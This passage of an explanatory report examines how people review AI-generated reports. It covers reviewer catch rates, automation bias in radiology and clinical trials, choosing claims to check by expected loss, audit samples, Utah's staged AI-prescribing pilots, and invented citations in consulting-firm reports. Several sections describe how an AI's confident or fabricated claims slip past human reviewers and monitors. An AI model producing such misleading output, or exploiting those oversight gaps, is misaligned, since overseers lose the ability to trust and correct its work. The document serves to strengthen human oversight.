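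Length is a bigger obstacle for deep research reports. If errors are independent, a ten-claim report has a 90% chance of containing no errors when at most about one claim in 95 is wrong. For a 200-claim report, the limit is about one in 1,900, so the method would have to delete a great deal. Marking 50 such reports would also take more than 4,000 hours, at the 25 minutes per claim that Huang and colleagues needed for technical reports.

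## What human reviewers catch and miss

Most of the methods described so far depend on people to mark the claims that set a conformal cut-off or to handle the cases that a system refers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers get 90% of referred cases right. In experiments, professionals often did much worse, and their results depended heavily on what they could see besides the report.

### Catch rates, false alarms and rare errors

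A reviewer's *catch rate*, which medical studies call sensitivity, is the share of wrong claims that the reviewer flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct claims that the reviewer flags. Both matter because a reviewer who flags every claim has a perfect catch rate but is no help.

Suppose the furniture shop's reviewer has a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and reads two reports of 200 claims each. These are the results to expect on average:

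| | Report with 20 wrong claims | Report with 2 wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 14 | 1.4 |
| Errors missed | 6 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 9 | 9.9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 61% | 12% |

In the second report, nearly nine flags in ten are false alarms, although the reviewer is just as skilled. In practice, the catch rate also tends to fall. After repeated false alarms, reviewers want more evidence before raising another flag, and they stop searching sooner if they have found nothing for an hour.

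Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured this effect in 2005 by asking volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. So an agent that makes fewer mistakes may be harder to review, because the reviewer gets out of the habit of finding them.

### Proofreading with only the text

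Radiology offers some of the best data on reviewers, because hospitals already have doctors check one another's reports. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 radiologists on 100 reports written by people. The researchers had planted 64 errors in half of the reports, such as "left" for "right" or a finding missing from the conclusion.

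| Radiologists | Lowest and highest catch rate | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in training | 36% and 53% | 45% |
| 4 fully trained | 66% and 70% | 68% |
| 4 senior | 72% and 94% | 81% |

The reviewers raised false alarms in only 2 to 8 of the 100 reports and spent about two to three minutes on each report. The best reviewer caught more than twice as many errors as the worst, so a system that learns when to defer to a person would need to account for which person is on duty.

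The language model DeepSeek-R1 caught 61% of the errors with instructions alone and 84% after seeing six example reports. In that test, 92% of its alarms were correct, but on 800 ordinary reports, where errors were less common, only 57% were correct.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used real errors instead of planted ones. Three radiologists read 300 reports containing 335 errors, at about a minute per report. The one with ten years of experience found and correctly classified 67% of the errors, the one with six years 53%, and the one with three years 45%. They will have noticed more than that, because errors they put in the wrong category didn't count. The model Qwen3 scored 96% and took six seconds per report.

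Every report in that comparison contained an error, whereas only 4.6% of the hospital's routine reports did. If rare errors are easier to miss, the same radiologists would probably catch a smaller share of the errors in routine reports.

Reviewers miss some errors and may disagree about which ones matter. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists read reports without knowing how many errors the researchers had planted. They logged an average of 4.2 errors in reports that contained five to seven planted errors, so they caught at most 84%. The researchers had meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings they logged to be insignificant.

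### What the finished report doesn't show

The radiologists in the studies by Shen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues worked from the text alone. They could notice that a report described a fracture and then concluded there was none. But if the original radiologist had overlooked the fracture, the report would have been consistent, and only someone with the image could have found the mistake.

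Omissions are hard to spot for the same reason. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, points out that the reader of a draft has to recognize that something is missing, with no wrong word on the page to notice.

For a data analysis, the data, the code and the record of what the agent ran are the equivalent of the image. Suppose the furniture shop's agent lost a month of orders while combining two tables. The sentence "Deliveries have taken two days longer since March" would look the same, so rereading it wouldn't help the reviewer find the error. A count of orders per month would reveal the gap in seconds.

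A finished report can also hide the fact that the agent searched for a convenient result. The study by Miao and colleagues showed that an analysis can be defensible on its own even when the reader cannot see how the agent arrived at it.

Access to the code solves only part of this problem. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. At least 11 systems therefore came with code but without a way to reproduce the results exactly.

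From code alone, a reviewer can see what an agent could have run, but not which settings it used, which version of the data it loaded, or how many times it tried. Without the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), a reviewer who reruns the code and gets 83% accuracy instead of the reported 86% can't tell whether the difference is due to chance or to a false report. Without an execution record, the reviewer can't tell whether 86% was the only result or the best of ten.

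Only 38% of the systems had any description of how their developers checked that a finding was new. This figure is less certain than the one for code because the people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about what had been released. The survey covers research systems, so commercial data agents may differ.

### Automation bias

The reviewers discussed so far were checking text written by people. When advice comes from a machine, reviewers may also trust it too much. *Automation bias*, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes this bias to how people use their limited attention, since checking a machine that is usually right seems a poor use of it.

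*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
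|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap comes from the help from right suggestions. But when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group followed it or made another mistake more than half of the time.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

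Physicians offered sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed ones. If the flawed advice affected scores only on the three cases where it appeared, the difference on those cases was about 23 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

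Pathologists were harder to sway in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated what share of the cells in a tissue sample were tumor cells, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. An answer was right if it put the share on the correct side of 25%. In 560 assessments, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times (7%) and from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% isn't comparable with the mammogram figures because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right.

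### When reviewing AI drafts worked

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, tested a more favorable arrangement. Three readers, a certified radiologist and two trainees, wrote reports on 20 chest CT scans, which they could view as they wrote. They started from either a standard template or an AI draft. The researchers had put one to three errors into half of the AI drafts.

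With the drafts, the median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds, though one reader was slower on average. The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38 for those that started from a template. This difference could easily be chance, but the planted errors didn't lead to noticeably worse reports. With only three readers, the study could have missed a moderate increase in errors. Several of the researchers also work for a company that sells radiology AI.

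Larger studies had similar results. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a study in which radiologists worked from AI drafts of chest X-ray reports. Their reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, and they recognized a widened space between the lungs in 90.8% of the X-rays that showed one, up from 84.3%. That study's corresponding author worked for the developer. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, reports that junior radiologists edited from AI drafts had an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for reports their colleagues wrote themselves.

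Human review can remove a large share of the errors in dictated notes. *For the record* cites a study in which 63.6% of speech-recognition notes had a clinically significant error before review and 7.8% had one afterwards. But review takes time. In simulated consultations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-generated note.

In these cases, the reviewers had something to compare the draft with. A radiologist can look at the scan, and a doctor who dictated a note knows what it should say. The manager of the furniture shop who reads that a change of courier slowed deliveries has nothing to check that claim against unless the agent supplies the data. But access to the evidence isn't enough, since the radiologists in the mammogram experiment had the images too.

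### How readers interpret uncertainty

A report can help its reviewer by showing how sure the system is, but readers can misinterpret these statements, especially when they use words instead of numbers. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues tested phrases from reports on climate change. The reports defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%, but many readers took it to mean something much lower. Printing the number beside the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

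Professionals also have trouble responding consistently to probabilities. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) summarizes an experiment in which intelligence analysts read probabilities as words or as visual displays. The analysts responded slightly more to differences in the wording than to differences in the displays, but were inconsistent with every format. A furniture shop that wants its staff to treat an 80% prediction differently from a 95% one would do better to attach an instruction to each number, such as "phone the courier if below 85%".

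How an AI phrases its uncertainty can also affect whether readers accept its mistakes. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that "I'm not sure, but..." made readers less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers to medical questions. "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

Long explanations can counteract such warnings. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a language model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the answers themselves were no more accurate. People's judgments improved when the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal confidence.

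In the puzzle experiment described in the section on selective prediction, Cohen and colleagues found that an AI's explanations made students more confident but not more accurate. The 27 students solved visual puzzles in three steps. They got 37.0% right working alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5), but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

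In two further experiments, other students received different kinds of support, and the best kind depended on the task. The AI answered six in ten questions correctly throughout.

| Support shown with the AI's answer | Visual puzzles: AI errors corrected | Logic questions: AI errors corrected | Logic questions: overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 37.5% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
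| Explanation by an AI | 16.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | – | 36.2% | 55.5% |

AI explanations had a clear advantage on the logic questions, but the differences on the visual puzzles weren't statistically significant. Readers can check a written argument about a logic question step by step, but they first have to translate a written account of a visual pattern back into shapes. The probabilities were also less useful on the logic questions, because the model often gave very high ones to wrong answers.

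The participants were students, not professionals, and the two tasks used different models, so the cause is uncertain. For reports, the results suggest showing a probability with a prediction, such as the one for order 4471, and an argument the reader can follow with a conclusion, such as the one about the courier. Even with the best support, the students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

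### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One way to limit automation bias is to have reviewers form their own view first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin diseases, then saw an AI's answer with links to its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (65%).

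That is far from perfect, but it compares well with the results of the radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion from the start. The comparison doesn't show that the order of the steps caused the gap, because the tasks were too different and Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer first. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. So the order may matter less for average accuracy than for how people respond when the AI is wrong.

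People are harder to sway when they are confident in their first judgment. Cohen and colleagues found that when a student and the AI disagreed on a puzzle, the least confident students switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, while the most confident switched 35.9% of the time. Confidence therefore helps students keep a right answer, but it also makes them less likely to correct a wrong one.

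Judging first also takes as long as doing the task without AI, which may cancel the time saved. A reviewer checking a conclusion from a dataset can do a shorter version. Before opening the courier report, the shop's manager could write down which orders should count, when delivery time starts and how large a slowdown would justify a change. The manager can then compare these notes with the agent's choices.

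### Links from claims to evidence

Links make claims easier to check, and in the skin disease study, reading the linked sources gave physicians useful information about which AI answers to trust. The physicians rated whether each source supported the AI's answer. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting source, the AI was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found none.

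It also made the remaining errors more dangerous:

| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, the physicians abandoned their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so the questions with misleading sources may have been harder. But the result makes sense because the AI chose the sources, so a reviewer who reads only those sees the evidence for a claim and perhaps none against it.

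For a claim that matters, the reviewer should therefore also run at least one search of their own. In the refund example, the reviewer could look for the courier's current terms on its website instead of following the link in the report.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Software can also mark the passages most likely to be wrong. Dreslin and Baweja describe a system that flagged cases on which experts would probably disagree and gave arguments for each side. Experts then reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases. But reviewers may assume that unmarked passages are safe.

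Evidence for this comes from mammography, where older software marked suspicious areas. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues gave readers mammograms that included cancers the software had missed. Readers who saw the software's marks recognized fewer of those cancers than readers who didn't.

Whether highlighting helps overall depends on what share of the errors it marks. Suppose a report contains ten wrong claims, and a reviewer without highlighting catches six. With highlighting, the reviewer catches 90% of the marked errors but only 30% of the unmarked ones. If the software marks seven of the ten, the reviewer catches 7.2 on average. If it marks four, the reviewer catches 5.4, which is worse than with no highlighting. At these invented rates, the software has to mark more than half of the errors to help. The agents that Luo and colleagues tested caught 61% of their own wrong solutions,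 which would be barely enough.

The choice of signal matters too. In a 2023 experiment, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 30 programmers correct AI-written code. Highlighting the parts the model had given a low probability was no better than no highlighting. Highlighting the parts a separate model predicted people would change helped them finish faster and make more targeted edits. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Adding visual explanations to the advice didn't eliminate the harm.

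## Where to spend limited review time

A reviewer may have time to check only 20 of a report's 100 claims. Which 20 to check depends on how likely each claim is to be wrong, how likely the reviewer is to notice if it is, and how much harm the error would do.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong and *L* the loss if a wrong claim stands. Let *d* be the chance that the reviewer catches the error and *c* the cost of the check. Accepting the claim unchecked has an expected loss of *pL*. Checking it costs *c*, and because the reviewer sometimes misses the error, an expected loss of *p*(1 − *d*)*L* remains. The check is worthwhile when

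*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If the reviewer is perfect and every error costs the same, this is Chow's rule from the section on selective prediction.

As before, a wrong delivery prediction costs the furniture shop $10, and a check that always gets the answer right costs $3. The agent is 80% confident in its prediction for order 4471, so checking it prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 1 × $10 = $2, which is less than the check costs. The agent is 90% confident that the new courier slowed deliveries. Suppose that wrongly cancelling the courier's contract would cost $5,000 and that a reviewer would catch a faulty analysis half of the time. If the 90% is accurate, a check prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $250, far more than the $30 cost of an hour's review. A reviewer who started with the least confident claim would check the order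 first, even though only the courier analysis is worth checking.

False alarms reduce the value of a check. If the reviewer rejects a correct claim with probability *f*, and each such rejection costs *F*, the shop should subtract (1 − *p*)*fF* from the left side of the rule.

Some organizations can't estimate the cost of an error but can say how many errors they will tolerate. The method Chatrath and colleagues used on hospital records suits them because it looks for the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target. That target counts trivial and disastrous errors equally, so the method also allows a separate limit on severe losses.

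The probability that a claim is wrong is often the hardest number to get. An AI's stated confidence is good enough for predictions that someone has tested on past cases. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* showed that it is much less useful for conclusions drawn from a dataset. For those, a better starting point is how often similar claims have been wrong before.

### Where errors gather

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured this for Kosmos, an AI research agent that works on a dataset for up to 12 hours. In an average run, Kosmos executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. The developers took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked expert scientists to judge each one without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

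| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74% to 92% |
| Statement from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis (an interpretation of the results) | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36% to 77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71% to 86% |

Synthesis statements made up 19% of the sample and 38% of the errors. The sample included only 19 such statements, so their true accuracy is very uncertain, but it is probably lower than that of the data analyses.

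The scientists also tested each type of statement differently. They tried to reproduce data analyses with their own code, and they searched for papers to check literature statements. They judged syntheses only on whether they followed from the report, and had to assume that the underlying results were right. A sound inference from a wrong result therefore counted as accurate, so the share of synthesis statements that are true may be below 57.9%.

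Two of the rejected statements show how much the work of checking can vary. Kosmos reported a strong correlation between two substances in the brains of mice. A scientist who redid the analysis found only a weak one and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up values for some of the animals, an error nobody could have noticed from the text. In the other case, one type of fat made up 31% of a group of membrane fats in cooled mice and 30% in mice kept warm. Kosmos interpreted the difference as an adaptation that could protect cell membranes. But the untreated mice fell in between and didn't differ clearly from either group, so a careful reader could question the interpretation using only the numbers in the report.

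Checking a synthesis can therefore be both quick and productive. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and the scientists who evaluated it noted that it makes overly strong claims.

Three reports from 2025 are weak evidence about other agents, and newer models may make fewer errors. But the pattern matches the findings in earlier sections, where agents also had the most trouble drawing a conclusion from mixed evidence and summarizing several pages at once. A reviewer with no better information should start with the passages where the agent combined results.

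### One hundred claims and 20 checks

An average Kosmos report has three or four sections of about 25 claims each, so 100 claims is a realistic length. Suppose the furniture shop receives a report of that size with these claims:

| Kind of claim | Number | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Loss if it stands | Loss prevented by one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions about orders | 60 | 25% | 100% | $10 | $2.50 |
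| Statements from sources | 25 | 20% | 90% | $100 | $18 |
| Conclusions from the data | 15 | 15% | 50% | $1,000 | $75 |

The losses and catch rates are invented. The error rates for sources and conclusions are close to those for Kosmos's literature and data-analysis statements. To give confidence-based review its best chance, suppose also that the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated, at 75% for every prediction, 80% for every source statement and 85% for every conclusion.

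The reviewer can make 20 checks. The last column gives the average loss that each way of choosing them would prevent.

| Method | Predictions checked | Source statements checked | Conclusions checked | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence first | 20 | 0 | 0 | $50 |
| At random | 12 | 5 | 3 | $345 |
| Highest *p* × *d* × *L* first | 0 | 5 | 15 | $1,215 |
| 16 by the rule, 4 at random from the rest | 2.9 | 2.1 | 15 | $1,171 |

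Checking the least confident claims first does worse than choosing at random, even though the confidence is perfectly accurate. It finds the most errors, about five compared with two under the rule, but those five are worth only $10 each. Judging a reviewer by the number of errors found would therefore reward the wrong method.

If every error cost $100, both methods would select the same 20 predictions. Confidence alone is therefore a good guide when the claims are all of one kind, such as readings of X-rays from the same clinic, but it works badly in a report that mixes delivery dates with advice about contracts.

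Without review, the expected loss from this report is $2,900. Following the rule reduces this to $1,685, including $1,125 from wrong conclusions that the reviewer checked and accepted. If the agent supplied its data and code, and this raised the catch rate for conclusions from 50% to 80%, the same 20 checks would prevent another $675 in losses. Better evidence can prevent more loss than extra checks, because 20 more checks under the rule would cover the other 20 source statements and prevent only $360.

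**When checks take different amounts of time.** In the table, every check takes the same amount of time. If instead an order or a source takes six minutes to check and a conclusion takes an hour, the reviewer should rank claims by the loss prevented per minute, which is $3.00 for a source statement, $1.25 for a conclusion and $0.42 for an order. In five and a half hours, a reviewer who starts with the sources can check all 25 and three conclusions, preventing $675. One who starts with the conclusions can check five of them and five sources, preventing $465.

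At $30 an hour, checking a source costs $3 and prevents $18 in losses, while checking a conclusion costs $30 and prevents $75. Both are worthwhile, so the shop should pay for enough time to check all 40 of these claims. It shouldn't check any of the orders, because each check costs $3 and prevents only $2.50.

Loss estimates don't have to be exact. The conclusions would stay at the top of the 20-check list even if each error cost $250 instead of $1,000. A reviewer who can sort claims into "trivial", "annoying" and "expensive" has most of the information needed to rank them.

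### Confident errors and the audit sample

If the rule's error probabilities come from the system's stated confidence, it can miss errors the system is sure about, just as a confidence cut-off can. In a real report, confidence would vary among the 25 source statements, and the reviewer would probably check the five least certain. The agent might have taken several of the others from the same outdated page and given them 95% confidence. Because the shop's reviews would never check such claims, it would go on assuming they are safe.

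An *audit sample* is a set of claims that the reviewer picks at random, whatever their confidence. In the example, the shop uses four of its 20 checks on a random sample of the 84 claims that the rule left out. The checks then prevent $44 less in expected losses, a drop of about 4%. But every claim now has some chance of being checked, and the shop gets an unbiased estimate of the error rate among claims it would otherwise accept unread.

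The claims to check have to be chosen at random. A reviewer who picks "a few at random" by eye will tend to pick claims that look odd or are easy to check. It is safer to number the claims and use a program to select which ones to check after the agent has finished the report.

If a share *r* of the claims is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks include no wrong claim is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This assumes there are many more claims than checks and errors don't cluster.

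| Checks | 10% wrong | 5% wrong | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 81% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 61% |

Four checks can't show that one report is sound. But if the shop gets a similar report every week, it will have checked 100 claims after 25 weeks. If 5% of the claims were wrong, those checks would almost certainly have found at least one error. These figures also assume that the reviewer recognizes every error. With a catch rate of *d*, the formula becomes (1 − *rd*)^*n*. If the reviewer catches half of the errors, the chance that 100 checks find nothing at a 5% error rate rises from 0.6% to 8%.

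Audits matter most for claims whose errors would otherwise go unnoticed. The shop will learn within days whether its delivery predictions came true, but it may never find out that a statement about the courier's terms was wrong. It could therefore draw more of its audit sample from the source statements, as long as it samples at random within each kind of claim and estimates each kind's error rate separately.

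When an audit finds an error, the reviewer should correct the claim, find the cause, and check every other claim that shares it, such as those based on the same web page or the same faulty table. In the example, the reviewer audited four of the 84 claims that the rule left out, so each audited claim represents 21. One error in a sample of four is a very rough measure, but it suggests that there are more.

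The shop should also update its error rates, without overreacting to a single case. Among 20 claims made with 95% confidence, there is a 64% chance of at least one error and only a 1.6% chance of four or more, if the confidence is perfectly calibrated. If an audit finds four or more errors, the shop should stop using the agent's confidence to decide what to skip until someone recalibrates it.

### Oversight that loosens in stages

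The less people know about a system, the more of its output they should check. Some organizations start by reviewing everything, then check less as results come in. Utah is testing this approach with the company Nolla Health, whose AI has been prescribing creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne since October 2026. Patients answer health questions and upload photos of their face, and the AI recommends a treatment.

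Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage slightly differently. It cites Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, as saying that this stage covers about the next 500 patients, which would end it at about the 600th.

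A physician who finds a mistake before the prescription goes out can prevent harm, while one who finds it afterwards can only limit the harm by contacting the patient. Later reviews still help estimate the error rate. The weekly check covers only an audit sample, so most patients in that stage get no physician review unless something else brings them to a clinician.

A first stage of 100 patients is enough to detect a common fault. If the AI chose an unsuitable treatment for one patient in 20, that stage would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one such case. Detecting rare harm takes many more patients. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of no case among the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of none among the first 500. The pilot would need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one case.

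A clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. After 100 patients with no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%. The weekly samples would add information slowly. If physicians checked 20 cases a week for a year, there would still be a 35% chance that an error occurring once in 1,000 cases would not appear in any of the 1,040 they checked.

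Fadul told KSL that Nolla had also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. A test that large could reveal a one-in-1,000 error in the AI's choices if the cases were realistic and the correct answers reliable. It can't show how real patients react to a treatment or what they leave out of their answers. Weekly check-ins with every patient may reveal such problems, and patients who don't improve go on to a clinician. Nolla also sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and any outcomes it has observed.

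Loosening review early is easier to justify for acne creams than for most medicines, because a typical error does little harm. Fadul said that his team, not the AI, handles anything that isn't topical. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months and states that it isn't an endorsement of Nolla's technology.

Utah required more reviews in an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If a harm affects one patient in 1,000, there is still a 29% chance that none of those 1,250 patients would experience it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system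 generally agreed with physicians in the first five months, but the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review.

Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that pilots of this kind turn continuous human review into occasional review. They do, but this can be reasonable if the evidence supports each step. Reaching a set number of patients isn't enough by itself. If physicians found two serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as 6%, and moving to later review would be hard to defend. The conditions for moving on should include a maximum error rate, and a higher rate should send the system back a stage. A new version of the AI should start again with full review, because earlier results may not apply to it.

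### When reports outnumber reviewers

The calculations so far assume a fixed number of checks, but tools that write reports faster also give reviewers more to read. The best measurements of this effect come from software, where developers normally have a colleague review each proposed change to the code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to double their output with AI. Ten months later, the company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

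| Share of changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |

As the total number of changes tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, so people did more careful reviewing than before but covered a much smaller share of the work. Most of the extra human effort went into approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

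This didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain. The results also come from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools. Data analysis may be riskier, because tests catch fewer of its errors.

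A heavy review load makes careless approvals more likely, though a silent approval isn't necessarily careless. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, reports that a heavy load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Some companies have stopped trying to keep up. The study quotes the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans" from the instructions that the company StrongDM gives its agents.

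When a reviewer has too many claims to check carefully, skimming all of them is usually a poor solution. If the furniture shop's reviewer spent the time for 20 careful checks on skimming all 100 claims, and caught errors only a fifth as often, skimming would prevent $345 of losses. Careful checks of 20 claims chosen by the rule would prevent $1,215. Skimming would do better only if the reviewer kept more than 70% of the normal catch rate while reading five times as fast.

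He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as output. A company should decide in advance which work can go ahead without human review, set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and keep track of what people no longer review. If a company's agent can write a report in half an hour, that may mean requesting fewer reports.

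## Errors in published reports and who is responsible

Since 2025, outsiders have found invented or misused sources in reports by three of the largest consulting firms and in a US government grant policy. Each organization published the text under its own name, so someone presumably approved it. Anyone who relies on a reviewer's signature has reason to ask how the errors got through and who answered for them.

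### Deloitte's reports for two governments

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a review of the computer system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book with a title outside the supposed author's field. He said he knew at once that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Fortune, 2025). He found about 20 errors in all, including an invented quotation from a court judgment.

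The department published a corrected version on October 3, and Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. The new version disclosed that the firm had used a language model from OpenAI, but Deloitte didn't publicly confirm that the model had caused the errors. The firm and the department maintained that the recommendations still stood.

Rudge was less sure after reading the new footnotes. In places, Deloitte had replaced one invented source with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim hadn't come from any particular source. If a finding stays in a report after its citation is removed, it may be based on other evidence or on no evidence at all.

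Deloitte's Canadian firm had similar trouble with a health staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, which cost the province nearly C$1.6 million. In November 2025, six months after the plan came out, a local news site, The Independent, reported that it contained at least four false citations, some to papers that don't exist. Deloitte said it had used AI for a small number of citations but not to write the report, and it stood by its recommendations. In both countries, the firm delivered the text and the government released it, but published accounts of the cases don't show who, if anyone, checked the references.

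### Promotional reports by KPMG and PwC

In October 2025, KPMG published a report on customer service and AI agents, with examples from companies around the world. It said that AI agents at the Swiss bank UBS work across investment advice, risk management and compliance. UBS called these claims "factually incorrect", according to *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed* (Umesh, 2026). The Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also objected to KPMG's claims about them. Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI* credits GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, with discovering the errors, and the Financial Times with confirming them.

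In the KPMG installment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, the company's investigators rated only five of the report's 45 citations as accurate. Another 28 pointed to a real source but had a paraphrased title or other wrong details, and 12 were too vague to trace. The investigators then compared the 33 traceable sources with the claims they were meant to support. Counting their verdicts gives this table:

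| GPTZero's rating of the citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated details (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

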